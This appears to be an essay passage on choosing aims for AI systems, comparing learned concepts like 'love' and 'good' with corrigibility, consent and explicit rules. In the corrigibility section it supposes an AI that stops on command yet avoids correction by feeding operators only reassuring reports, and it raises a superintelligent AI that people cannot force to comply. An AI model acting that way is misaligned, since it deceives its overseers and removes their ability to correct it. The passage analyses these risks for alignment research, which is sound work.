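Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense. The document doesn't supply those meanings, so Claude has to rely on what it learned from human writing, which is also where it learned its emotion concepts. Instructions that use these words can work only as well as Claude has learned what they mean.

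Using a model's learned concept of love as its aim has a strong advantage over writing a definition of goodness. Any definition short enough to write down would leave gaps for a capable system to find, and a concept learned from millions of examples should leave fewer. But any mistakes in the learned concept carry over into the aim. If the model's concept of love is mostly tenderness, telling it to use "love" in the ordinary sense won't reveal the mistake, because it already treats that concept as the ordinary sense.

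The phrase "ordinary meaning" can refer to how people actually apply a word, or to what they are trying to describe when they apply it, which they could be wrong about. The difference matters for moral progress. A model might be trained only on books from a slave-owning society in which most writers called slavery good. If it used "good" the way those writers applied it, it would have to call slavery good too. But if it used the word for what they were trying to describe, it could conclude that they were mistaken, because the slaves' suffering was bad by the writers' own standards for everyone else.

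Neither reading settles every dispute. Ruth and Clare both use "good" in its ordinary meaning and still disagree about what to tell their father. An AI advising them could explain what each choice would involve, suggest ways to find out what he would want, and leave the decision to the family, as a sensible outsider probably would. But if the father asks the AI directly whether he is dying, it can't stay neutral, because he could infer a lot from an evasive answer.

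### Less loaded aims

Given these difficulties, builders might prefer aims that don't mention love or goodness. They could make an AI accept correction, act only with people's consent, or follow explicit rules. By the same questions as before, these aims look simpler:

| Aim | Who settles doubtful cases? | What if a person wants something else? | What if another person would suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
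| Accept correction | Whoever may correct the AI | The corrector decides | The corrector decides |
| Act only with consent | The person, if she is competent and informed | Her refusal wins | It depends on whose consent the AI needs |
| Follow explicit rules | The authors of the rules | The rule wins | It depends on what the authors foresaw |

Accepting correction seems the most mechanical of these, since whether an AI stops when an operator presses a button doesn't depend on anyone's outlook. But an AI that always stops when the button is pressed could still avoid correction by telling the operator only reassuring things. To prevent this, builders have to forbid manipulation, and whether an influence counts as manipulation depends partly on whether the operator would accept it if she understood it. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that accepting correction is a reflective concept.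 If, as Wentworth suspects, the same behaviour has a more direct description, builders could use that instead.

Consent has a similar problem. The widow may agree to send her savings to the man she met online, and an AI that needs only her "yes" will send them. An AI that first checks whether she understands the risk must judge how much understanding is enough. Courts have developed public standards for this, as they have for marriage, so the meaning of "consent" varies less between speakers than the meaning of "love" does. But requiring consent doesn't tell an AI what to do for an unconscious patient, who can neither agree nor refuse.

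Explicit rules work well for outcomes that people can list, such as poisoned water. But a rule broad enough to cover ordinary life, such as "do no harm", leads to the same disagreement the daughters had.

So these aims reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of manipulation will still stop when someone presses the button, whereas a slightly wrong idea of love could affect everything the AI does. People could also correct a mistaken idea of love, as long as the AI lets them. Hinton's proposal gives up this safeguard, because people couldn't dismiss an AI that acts as their mother.

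To combine love with correction, builders would need an AI that accepts correction even when it believes the correction will hurt people it loves. A parent can do something similar. A mother who is convinced that a custody order is bad for her son may obey it while she appeals, without loving him any less. She obeys partly because she knows she could be wrong about what is good for him, and partly because the court can enforce the order. A superintelligent AI might have only the first reason, because people might be unable to force it to comply.
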